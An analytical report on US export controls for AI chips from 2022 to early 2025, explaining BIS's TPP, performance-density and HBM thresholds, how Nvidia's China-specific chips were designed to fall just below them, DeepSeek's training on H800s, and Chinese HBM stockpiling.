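TSMC seems to have had trouble with the calculation too. In October, Taipei Times (2022) carried a Bloomberg report that TSMC and Biren had reviewed the designs and concluded that the rule did not cover them. By early November, TSMC had suspended work for Biren because it was no longer sure of that conclusion.

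SemiAnalysis pointed to gaps in the text that could explain the doubt. The two dies inside a BR100 exchange data at 896 GB/s. If "integrated circuit" meant the finished package, that traffic was internal and didn't count. If it meant each die, the BR100 was over the limit no matter how many outside links it had. SemiAnalysis also doubted that the government could verify that Biren had really disabled the eighth link.

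| Chip | Arithmetic score | Counted transfer rate | Met both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |
| BR100 as announced | about 16,400 | 640 GB/s | Yes |
| BR100 as revised | about 16,400 | 576 GB/s | No, if the package is the unit |

The Nvidia rows give the bandwidth of the GPU links only.

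### Why two joined conditions are easy to escape

When a rule controls only chips that meet two thresholds, a designer can avoid it by keeping a chip below either one, and the rule then places no limit on the other quantity. A chip with less than 600 GB/s of chip-to-chip bandwidth could have a score of 5,000 or 50,000 and still not be controlled. A designer would sensibly reduce whichever property matters less to the maker and its customers.

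For the H100, reducing link bandwidth was clearly the better choice, because getting under the 4,800 threshold would have meant giving up 70% of its arithmetic speed. The choice is less obvious for the A100. A permanent 4% cut in arithmetic speed would have been enough, but Nvidia gave up a third of the link bandwidth instead. The company may have wanted a method that would also work for the H100.

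A designer can often make such a cut late, by disabling circuits on an existing die. But TechNode reports that Alibaba's chip unit was studying a redesign of its new 5-nanometre processor that could take months and cost more than $10 million. That cost is still small compared with the roughly $400 million of Chinese sales that Nvidia had said were at risk in a single quarter.

Replacing "and" with "or" at the same thresholds would have closed this route, but it would also have required licences for fast gaming cards and large network switches. BIS could instead have kept both tests and set the transfer limit much lower, so that designers avoiding the rule this way would have had to slow their chips' links much further. How well that would have worked depends on how much slow links impair training.

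### What the slower links cost in training

Dividing a chip's arithmetic rate by its link bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform per byte exchanged to avoid waiting on its links. The A100 needs 520 operations per byte, the A800 780, the H100 about 1,100 and the H800 about 2,470. The H800 is therefore much less balanced than the H100, but how much performance it loses in practice depends on how often a program communicates and whether it can calculate while it does so.

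Early estimates of the loss were fairly low. Naveen Rao, whose company MosaicML sold software for training models on limited hardware, told Reuters in 2023 that he expected a slowdown of 10 to 30 percent. Another industry source thought a training run might cost $20 million instead of $10 million, and said Alibaba or Baidu could tolerate that. Tencent expected the H800 to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. These were forecasts, since Nvidia had not yet shipped the chip in volume. Tencent's figure also shows only that the H800 was better than what Tencent already had.

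DeepSeek's papers are better evidence because they describe a completed training run. The company trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. In most layers the model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly move between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication would have taken about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

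DeepSeek changed both the software and the model to avoid this:

- **Scheduling.** A method called DualPipe runs two batches of work through the chips in opposite directions. While a chip calculates for one, it sends and receives data for the other, which hides most of the communication time.
- **Routing.** Each chip's network connection to other servers carries 50 GB/s, while the links inside a server manage about 160 GB/s each way in practice. DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and the faster links then distribute it to the right chips, so the worst case is four network transfers per token instead of eight.
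- **Division of the work.** Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications between chips and makes them exchange results in every layer. DeepSeek avoided it in training because the reduced links made it inefficient.

These methods left less of the chip for computation, because DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, or 15%, to moving data. The limit on routing also restricts which experts a token can use.

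The run still went well, processing 273 billion tokens a day by Zhao and colleagues' measurement. At that rate, the full training set of 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 54 days. The 43.7% figure somewhat overstates utilisation, because the engineers compared their speed with the chip's 16-bit peak although most of the matrix arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes up to twice as fast.

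It is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's effort the export rule caused. The slowest part of the system was the network between servers, but the H800's reduced links are inside each server. A developer with H100s would also have had to spread experts over several servers and would have used part of each chip for communication. The clearest effect of the rule is the loss of tensor parallelism. Only the same run on H100s could show the total effect, but DeepSeek's results fit Rao's estimate better than a doubling.

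They also depend on unusual engineering. A company without DeepSeek's programmers would presumably have lost more, at least until DeepSeek published its communication software for others to use.

The reduced links mattered even less for serving the finished model. During decode, DeepSeek sends tokens between experts directly over the network, without the extra step through the links inside the server. The H800 also kept its fast memory, which decode mostly depends on, so a rule aimed at training did little to limit inference.

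The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the bandwidth between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

### A lawful product or a defective rule

Nvidia treated the threshold BIS had published as a specification and built the A800 to fall below it. In a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times, Nvidia said that it followed the regulation and kept its products as competitive as it could in both markets. Nvidia has a strong legal argument that the rule allowed for the A800. BIS had meant to leave most trade alone, and Reuters reported that one aim of the policy was to avoid a shock that would make Chinese companies abandon American chips and build their own.

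Nvidia also argued that the rule would become more effective over time. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the gap between the two markets would "grow quickly" as training requirements doubled every six to twelve months. The gap in link bandwidth did grow. Nvidia's chip for China had two thirds of the A100's link bandwidth, and its successor had less than half of the H100's. But the arithmetic score of the best chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence tripled between November 2022 and March 2023, and the rule would not have stopped it from tripling again.

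That was incompatible with keeping as large a lead as possible, and officials came to see the rule as defective. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the two-part test, including its limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth, to achieve the 2022 rule's goals "more effectively". Fortune (2023) described the A800 and H800 as a "clever tweak" that the Biden administration now wanted to stop. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) told clients that the two chips had been "just outside the scope" of the old rule and that BIS was closing loopholes. BIS did not limit chip-to-chip bandwidth again until 2025.

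## October 2023: thresholds on total performance and performance density

BIS released its revision on October 17, 2023, and published it in the Federal Register on October 25 as 88 FR 73458. Most of it was due to take effect on November 17, but IFP reports that the government told Nvidia on October 23 to stop exporting the H800 immediately. By then the chip had been on sale for nearly seven months.

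Under the new version of 3A090, a data-centre chip with an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. For chips below 4,800, BIS added a test of how much arithmetic a chip can do per square millimetre of silicon. BIS still set no limit on memory bandwidth.

### Total processing performance

BIS renamed the arithmetic score total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more carefully:

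TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these steps make up most of the computation in AI models. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The 2022 rule had referred only to "operations", and one commenter pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition of that word. BIS considered writing a guide to the calculation, like the one it had published for Adjusted Peak Performance, but simplified the definition instead.

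The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one, the exporter uses 16. The length of the running total, often 32 bits, does not count. As before, the exporter uses the format with the highest score and ignores any speed gained by skipping zeros.

The H20 shows why BIS multiplies by bit length. IFP lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 148 trillion at 16 bits and 74 trillion in TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits in memory. All three give the same result:

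296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 74 × 32 = 2,368

BIS's separate limit on supercomputers makes no such adjustment, and analysts differ on how many H20s would reach its threshold for 32-bit arithmetic. IFP used the chip's TF32 speed and found that about 2,700 would. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) put the number at about 4,550, which matches a calculation using the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second.

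If a package contains several processor dies, the exporter adds up their scores, because BIS's list of integrated circuits includes multichip circuits. Each of the two dies in Biren's BR100 scored about 8,200, so it no longer mattered whether the chip was scored by package or by die.

### Performance density

The second measure divides this score by area:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

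The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Nearly all leading manufacturing processes have used them since the mid-2010s. DRAM dies do not count, so adding memory stacks leaves the density unchanged. Logic dies made with older, planar processes do not count either, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding a large, cheap one to the package.

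BIS clarified this definition in its December *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) reports that, according to BIS, the entire area of a logic die counts, including its built-in memory. By the same reasoning, circuits that the maker has disabled should count too.

BIS added the performance density threshold to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with "a larger number of smaller" data-centre chips that together would be as powerful as a restricted one. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre die has a TPP of 8,000. A designer could split it into two 400-square-millimetre dies and sell them separately. Each would have a TPP of 4,000, below the main threshold, but its performance density would still be 10 because TPP and area would both halve.

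The density test, however, applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten chips just below that level have about as much arithmetic capacity as one H100, whatever their density. If BIS had kept only the 4,800 threshold, a buyer would have needed just four chips below that threshold. The density test therefore left the workaround possible but made it more expensive, since ten chips need more boards and links than four.

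### The thresholds

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for exporting data-centre chips under paragraph a to China. Paragraph b covers less powerful chips that BIS believed a developer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. BIS created a licence exception for these chips called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment to China, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence.

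BIS did not say how it chose 5.92, but the number is consistent with the 2022 threshold. Dividing a TPP of 4,800 by 5.92 gives 811 square millimetres, which is almost exactly the size of the H100's die (814) and close to the largest die that a lithography machine can expose. BIS seems to have taken the old limit for a full-sized die and applied it to smaller dies in proportion to their area.

Without the condition on links, many gaming cards would have needed licences. BIS therefore excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more remained controlled, but exporters could use NAC for them. As a result, the legal status of some chips depended on how companies advertised them, which is harder to check than a chip's speed.

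BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to about 45 countries in all, because it feared that buyers elsewhere would pass chips on. It reviewed applications for most customers in the covered countries outside Country Group D:5 with a presumption of approval.

A designer can use the table to work out the fastest data-centre chip that stays outside 3A090. A TPP below 1,600 is always permissible. Between 1,600 and 2,400, the TPP must be less than 3.2 times the die area in square millimetres, and between 2,400 and 4,800 it must be less than 1.6 times the area. This last option requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the largest possible die. A single-die chip therefore has to stay below 2,400, and it needs a die of about 750 square millimetres to get close to that figure.

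### Why BIS dropped the link test

BIS explained the new density test but not the removal of the old bandwidth test. It said only that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, presumably the A800 and H800. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was keeping the measure in 3A090, although the new text of 3A090 does not contain it. A limit of 150 GB/s remained in 3A991, which carries much lighter controls.

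The likely reason is that a chip had to meet both of the 2022 tests to be controlled, so removing one could only widen the control. But it also let designers give a chip below the TPP limits the fastest links they could build.

BIS remained interested in the links between chips and asked the public about exempting products whose hardware prevents them from working in large clusters. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with each other but at no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the group, and they would use cryptographic signatures to recognise each other. Customers could then train small and medium models but not the largest ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for 99% of the American industry's revenue, warned that foreign customers would avoid chips with such mechanisms for fear of US government monitoring.

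### What the industry objected to

The association complained that NAC was in practice a new licence requirement, because exporters still had to wait for the government's decision. BIS had also published the rule before deciding how to review the notifications, and it expected 3,000 of them a year. Later guidance supports the complaint. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, BIS told exporters not to expect routine approval after 25 days. A correction to the rule then required them to state the chip's TPP and performance density and attach a data sheet, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* reports.

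The association also objected to the treatment of small, dense chips, and asked BIS to allow NAC for data-centre chips under 3A090.a.2 with a TPP below 4,800. Under the table's thresholds, a slower chip can face stricter treatment than a faster one. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 on an 800-square-millimetre die has a density just under 5.92, so its maker can use NAC. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on a 270-square-millimetre die has a density just over 5.92, so it faces a presumption of denial, although it is only about a third as fast. BIS could reply that buyers would combine small, efficient chips. How well those chips would work together depends on the links between them, which 3A090 no longer measured.

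The association also wanted an exclusion for mass-market chips, modelled on an existing one for software that anyone can buy in a shop or online. It was making the controllability argument from the computer controls of the 1990s. That argument fits gaming cards well but data-centre chips badly, because only a few companies make data-centre chips and most are sold to large buyers.

The association's broadest objection was to lowering the thresholds at all. It argued that when a government restricts only the very best products, a foreign competitor has little reason to spend heavily on catching up, because the market is small and the target keeps moving. Restricting mid-range products too, it said, gives the competitor a much larger market, and revenue from that market can fund the investment. The argument applied directly to this rule, because BIS had reduced the TPP at which a data-centre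 chip might need approval from 4,800 to 1,600.

### Four chips just under the lines

Reports of three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, appeared within a month of the rule. A gaming card, the RTX 4090D, followed at the end of December. The table uses commonly reported speeds and die areas. BIS has not published its own calculations for these products.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth | Threshold just above it |
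|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | about 1,910 | 609 | 3.1 | 864 GB/s | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | about 1,540 | 295 | 5.2 | 300 GB/s | TPP of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | 1,008 GB/s | TPP of 4,800 |

The H20 is an H100 with most of its arithmetic circuits disabled. Its density is 2.9, so it would fall under 3A090.b.1 if its TPP were 1.4% higher. The L20 uses the smaller die of the L40S. Its TPP is well above 1,600, so its density has to stay below 3.2, and it is about 2% under that limit. The L2's die is smaller still. Nvidia would have had to reduce the chip's TPP to about 940 to get its density below 3.2, so it kept the TPP under 1,600 instead, where density does not matter.

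Each data-centre chip thus has 96 to 99% of the greatest TPP that the thresholds allow for its die.

The RTX 4090D depends on the exclusion for gaming products. With a density of 7.7, it would fall under 3A090.a.2 if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. The original RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, and disabling 11% of its cores brought the Chinese version under 4,800. The 4090D has twice the TPP of the H20 but a quarter of its memory bandwidth, and it lacks Nvidia's fast links between chips.

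### What the H20 kept

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. It holds 96 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the standard H100. Its links run at up to 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Nvidia had reduced link speed and kept arithmetic speed in 2022, but it did the reverse a year later because BIS had changed the quantity it measured.

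The revision largely achieved BIS's aim of controlling chips for training. IFP looked at Hunyuan-Large, a model the Chinese company Tencent appears to have trained on H20s with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On 2,700 H20s, this would take four months if the chips ran at 90% of their peak speed and nine months at a more realistic 40%. The same number of H100s, each 6.7 times as fast, could finish within six weeks at equal utilisation.

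Under the roofline model, the H20 needs only 37 operations per byte of memory traffic to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, while the H100 needs about 295. During inference, decode for a small number of users requires far fewer than 37 operations per byte, so the circuits that Nvidia disabled would have been idle anyway.

IFP's figure of a 20% advantage over the H100 in inference comes from an article that SemiAnalysis published on November 9, 2023, three weeks after the rule, so it is very unlikely to rest on customers' tests of the finished product. It is best understood as an estimate for workloads limited by memory bandwidth.

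The following ceilings are for eight-chip servers running a 70-billion-parameter model with Llama's architecture, 8-bit weights and arithmetic, and a 16-bit attention cache. They exclude communication between chips and all fixed delays, so real servers would be slower, and the gap between servers for a single user would probably be narrower.

| Task | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.09 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
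| Writing for one user, short prompt | 380 tokens/s | 460 tokens/s |
| Writing for 400 users, 4,000 tokens of context each | 18,000 tokens/s in total | 17,000 tokens/s in total |
| Writing for 400 users, 500 tokens of context each | 79,000 tokens/s in total | 17,000 tokens/s in total |

The H20s are faster for a single user. For 400 users with medium-length conversations, the two servers are nearly equal because both spend much of their time reading attention caches. With short conversations there is little cache to read, and arithmetic limits the H20s to 17,000 tokens per second, while the H100s produce almost five times as many. The H20s also take nearly seven times as long to process a prompt. So "20% faster at inference" is about right for long answers to few users but quite wrong for a busy service with short exchanges.

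Demand shifted towards work that suits the H20. Reasoning models, which OpenAI and DeepSeek released from late 2024, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and most of that work is decode. Developers also use inference during training, to generate practice data and to let a model attempt problems and learn from the results. IFP therefore argued that inference had become essential to building advanced models and that the thresholds were out of date. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same argument in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), which described the H20 as a "bespoke" inference chip. That description is misleading about the chip's origin, because an engineer designing a chip for inference would have no reason to disable working arithmetic circuits that would speed up the processing of prompts and large batches.

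BIS had some warning that memory would matter. IFP cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips in February 2024, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. In the October 2023 rule, BIS also told foundries to treat high-bandwidth memory (HBM), together with more than 50 billion transistors, as a sign that a chip probably needed a licence. BIS knew that advanced AI chips used HBM but did not include memory in the test for the chips themselves.

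### Whether the H20 should have been for sale

Nvidia disputed the view that the H20 was a mistake that needed correcting. After the US imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025, Huang told investors that American policy was based on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he said was clearly wrong. Nvidia believed Chinese developers would turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which would use the revenue to develop better chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association had made a more general version of this argument a year earlier.

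Nvidia's supporters could also point out that the H20 was much weaker overall than the chips American companies were buying. The House Select Committee on the CCP argued that the H20 should instead be compared with chips that China could make in quantity, and considered it far superior to those, especially in memory.

The production figures for 2025 support the committee. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, while Chinese companies had ordered some 1.3 million H20s. IFP put Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at about 60% of an H100 in inference. If an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s, the order was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, and Huawei's output was equivalent to 120,000. Even the million or so 910Cs that IFP thought Huawei might eventually build from stockpiled parts would have provided less than half the capacity of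 the order. For short exchanges, the H20 should be valued at much less than an H100, which makes the gap considerably smaller.

These numbers show that in 2025 China had no replacement for the H20 in comparable quantity, so a licence requirement could deprive Chinese companies of a large amount of inference capacity, at least for a time. They do not settle Nvidia's argument, which was about what Huawei could make several years later with revenue from customers Nvidia could no longer serve.

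## December 2024: high-bandwidth memory becomes a controlled item

Huawei's AI chips depended on imported memory. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, and Chinese designers bought most of their HBM from Samsung. Memory accounts for about half the production cost of a modern AI chip, yet the 2022 and 2023 thresholds applied only to processors. Chinese companies could therefore keep buying HBM in very large volumes, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

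On December 2, 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph c to ECCN 3A090, making memory bandwidth a licensing criterion in the AI chip controls for the first time. BIS reasoned that slow memory keeps a fast processor from reaching its full capabilities and that Chinese AI chips "rely upon imported HBM", so a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips. Paragraph c therefore limits the chips China can build, in addition to the limits that paragraphs a and b place on the chips it can buy.

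### Bandwidth per square millimetre

Memory falls under 3A090.c if its memory bandwidth density is greater than 2:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

If a stack comes in a package of its own, the exporter uses the bandwidth and the area of the package.

The control covers any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it conforms to the JEDEC standard named HBM. If BIS had controlled only memory sold as "HBM", a manufacturer could have changed a detail of the design and sold nearly the same memory under another name.

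A limit on the bandwidth of each stack would also have been easy to avoid because, as BIS pointed out, a designer could use more, smaller stacks "at little additional cost". Suppose a processor has room beside it for 660 mm² of memory, enough for six stacks of 110 mm². Under a limit of 220 GB/s per stack, a designer could fit twelve stacks of half that size and reach 2,640 GB/s. A limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre would cap the total at 1,320 GB/s however the designer divided the space.

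Performance density serves much the same purpose for processors. Unlike that test, paragraph c has no minimum, so it covers even the smallest stack.

### Which memory exceeds the limits

The rule also sets a second threshold, at 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Memory between 2 and 3.3 needs a licence unless the seller qualifies for the new License Exception HBM. Memory at 3.3 or above is not eligible for the exception.

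BIS did not publish densities for individual products. *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article in the computing trade publication The Next Platform, assumed an area of 100 to 125 mm² for the memory dies. The table applies that range to three generations of HBM. For GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, it uses an assumed package size of 12 by 14 mm.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Status for China |
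|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip | 128 GB/s | 0.76 | not under 3A090.c |
| HBM2, early version | 256 GB/s | 2.05–2.56 | licence or exception |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 GB/s | 2.46–3.07 | licence or exception |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 3.69–4.61 | licence |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 6.55–8.19 | licence |

Most of these results would hold even if the assumed areas were well off. An HBM2E stack would need an area of about 140 mm² to fall below 3.3, and a GDDR7 chip would need an area under 64 mm² to exceed 2. The HBM2 result is less certain, because the faster version would reach 3.3 if its area were 93 mm² or less. BIS stated that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded 2.

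The upper number, 3.3, seems to separate HBM2, which dates from 2016, from everything newer. Government officials told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 go to China under strict checks. Both CSIS and The Next Platform say the restriction on China begins at 3.3, but under the rule's text it begins at 2. To sell HBM2 to a Chinese company, the seller therefore still has to meet every condition of the exception.

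Nvidia had kept its chips for China competitive by reducing whichever property BIS measured, but a memory maker has fewer options. To fall outside paragraph c, a stack of 100 to 125 mm² would have to slow down to between 200 and 250 GB/s, less than the early version of HBM2. A larger package would also lower an HBM3 stack's bandwidth density, but it would have to be about 410 mm², half the area of the H100's processor die, and space next to a processor is scarce.

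### Buyers, licences and the exception

Paragraph c applies to shipments to Macau and Country Group D:5, fewer countries than paragraphs a and b cover. It also applies to companies based there wherever they take delivery, so Huawei cannot have a subsidiary in Vietnam buy the memory. BIS extended its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to HBM, so the controls also cover HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which manufacture with American equipment. BIS reviews license applications to supply Chinese companies under a presumption of denial, and those to supply American or other foreign companies operating in China under a presumption of approval.

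BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers memory that a packaging plant will combine with a modest processor. The seller must be based in the United States or a partner country such as South Korea, and its ultimate parent cannot be based in a D:5 country. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the seller, not through a distributor, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. The exception does not apply if the packaging plant is in a D:5 country and also produces advanced chips.

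The remaining checks depend on who runs the packaging site:

- **An American or partner-country company** must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the named designer. Taiwanese packaging companies belong to this group.
- **Any other company** must send the finished chips back to the seller. The seller counts the HBM units inside them and compares the total with the number it shipped, before the chips go to the buyer.

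If more than 1% of the units are missing from the returned chips, the seller must stop supplying that designer and that site until it resolves the discrepancy. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten reports a year.

Normally, the finished chip must also stay below the 3A090 thresholds for TPP and performance density. The text contains only these thresholds, although CSIS describes the condition as a ban on using the memory for AI. A Chinese designer could in principle combine a processor with a TPP of 1,500 and six of the faster HBM2 stacks. The chip would have about 1,840 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a little under half the H20's, and could be useful for inference.

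BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2026, mainly for companies that handle HBM in China for products that will be used elsewhere. According to Covington, BIS appears to have made a drafting error. The licence lifts a requirement that does not apply to HBM, when BIS probably meant to lift the one that does.

### Memory inside a finished chip

Paragraph c does not cover a package that combines HBM with a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Such a package needs a licence only if the processor falls under paragraph a or b. BIS clarified that a base die that serves as a control interface does not take an HBM stack out of paragraph c. Otherwise every HBM stack could have counted as a combination of memory and logic.

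The rules for finished products did not adequately control memory bandwidth, although BIS argued that they were "sufficient" to deal with any HBM inside those products. Nvidia's H20 was already an example of this gap. From the end of December 2024, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy even one HBM3 stack, but could still buy as many H20s, which contain HBM, as Nvidia would sell.

This makes sense if the only aim was to hold back Chinese chipmakers, since Huawei lost its memory supply while Nvidia kept its customers. It is harder to reconcile with BIS's statement in the same rule that HBM is critical to both AI training and inference. BIS did not restrict the H20 until the following April.

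The exclusion also gave companies a way to ship memory to China. AI Frontiers writes that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors, and that the packages appeared to comply with the rules even though buyers in China could easily recover the memory. The exception's counting requirement did not prevent this, because a seller of finished chips outside 3A090 does not need the exception.

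The rule arguably covered these packages already, although AI Frontiers calls this a loophole. If a package contains expensive memory and a processor that does almost nothing, it is hard to argue that its dominant function is processing. But BIS did not define "dominant function" or set a numerical threshold for it, such as a minimum ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. A customs officer cannot easily apply the test to a sealed package.

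The revenues of the companies involved returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis thinks the trade has stopped. This is reasonable evidence that large-scale trade ended, but it would not reveal small-scale trade or trade that had moved to other companies.

### Thirteen million stacks

The rule took effect on December 2, but BIS gave companies until December 31 to comply with the HBM requirement. Officials had also been signalling for about nine months that controls were coming, and Chinese buyers used the time to buy HBM before the controls applied.

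The most detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis counted 13 million stacks in Chinese stockpiles, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the last month. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung and values that month's shipments at more than $1 billion.

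At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. The 7 million from the last month would supply 875,000 of them, so the four-week delay accounts for more than half the stockpile. BIS had reason to give manufacturers time to adjust, but it could have applied the requirement to new shipments immediately and given extra time only to foreign companies with packaging plants in China.

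SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. But Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Those chips would use only 2.4 million stacks. Either Huawei's other chips and other Chinese companies were using far more memory than the 910C, or the stockpile would last longer than SemiAnalysis expected.

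The HBM control reduces Chinese output only if memory runs out before processors do. If Huawei could make just 200,000 advanced chips a year, as BIS's head estimated for 2025, the memory stockpile would last eight years. But Particle.news also cites an estimate that Huawei had stored nearly 3 million processor dies made by TSMC. The 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.5 million chips, roughly as many as the memory would support. On those figures, the two stockpiles would run out at about the same time, and Huawei would then need new sources of both.

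China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory was a serious constraint. The Decoder reports that Beijing asked for looser restrictions on HBM, but not for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Beijing may have had several reasons for this request, but it fits SemiAnalysis's view that HBM was the main bottleneck.

### The memory makers

Samsung had the most to lose, since Wang estimated that China accounted for 20% of its HBM revenue in 2024. He expected little effect on SK Hynix and Micron, which sold mostly to Nvidia and other non-Chinese customers. Both had already sold their production until late 2025. Samsung was having trouble getting its most advanced HBM approved by Nvidia, the largest buyer, so it could not easily shift its Chinese sales there. The Next Platform said other chip designers would benefit because they could buy the memory that China could not.

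Wang also estimated that Chinese AI chips used only 1% of the world's HBM in 2024. If Samsung had even a quarter of the world market, a 20% China share of its HBM sales would have been about 5% of the world total. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Chinese companies were storing most of what they bought.

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to identify their components, found HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C. According to Particle.news, the two companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after export controls in 2020. That may well be true, since Huawei could have obtained the memory through other buyers. Their statements do not cover sales to other Chinese companies, most of which needed no licence for HBM until 31 December 2024.

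Several Chinese industry associations responded by warning their members that American chips were unreliable. Wang expected the control to push Chinese designers towards domestic memory and increase investment in it. The Semiconductor Industry Association had made a similar argument about processors, but China was starting from a lower base in memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, had only recently begun mass production of HBM2.

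### Which memory factories count as advanced

Restricting imports of HBM would achieve little if Chinese factories could buy the equipment to make it. Since October 2022, BIS had restricted the supply of almost any American goods or services to factories in China that produce "advanced-node" chips. The December 2024 rule changed how BIS decides which DRAM counts as advanced-node.

DRAM originally counted as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features on a die, and roughly measures how finely a factory can print. BIS found that a factory could fit in much more memory without printing more finely, by arranging the cells more compactly or stacking the dies, so the old definition did not cover HBM. The December rule dropped half-pitch and instead counted DRAM as advanced if each memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres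 or if the memory held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

For a stack, the exporter adds up the capacity of all the dies but counts the area only once. An 8-gigabyte HBM2 stack holds 64 gigabits, so at 100 mm² its density is 0.64 gigabits per square millimetre, more than twice the limit. Each of its eight dies would have a density of 0.08 if measured alone.

BIS had to correct the numbers six weeks later. It had taken them from an industry roadmap's description of 18-nanometre DRAM, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that real products differed from this theoretical model. As a result, the December definition missed some factories that BIS had meant to cover. The new rule, which also introduced checks on chip packaging, revised both limits and added a third test:

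| Test for advanced DRAM | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell area | below 0.0019 µm² | below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | above 0.288 Gb/mm² | above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | no test | more than 3,000 |

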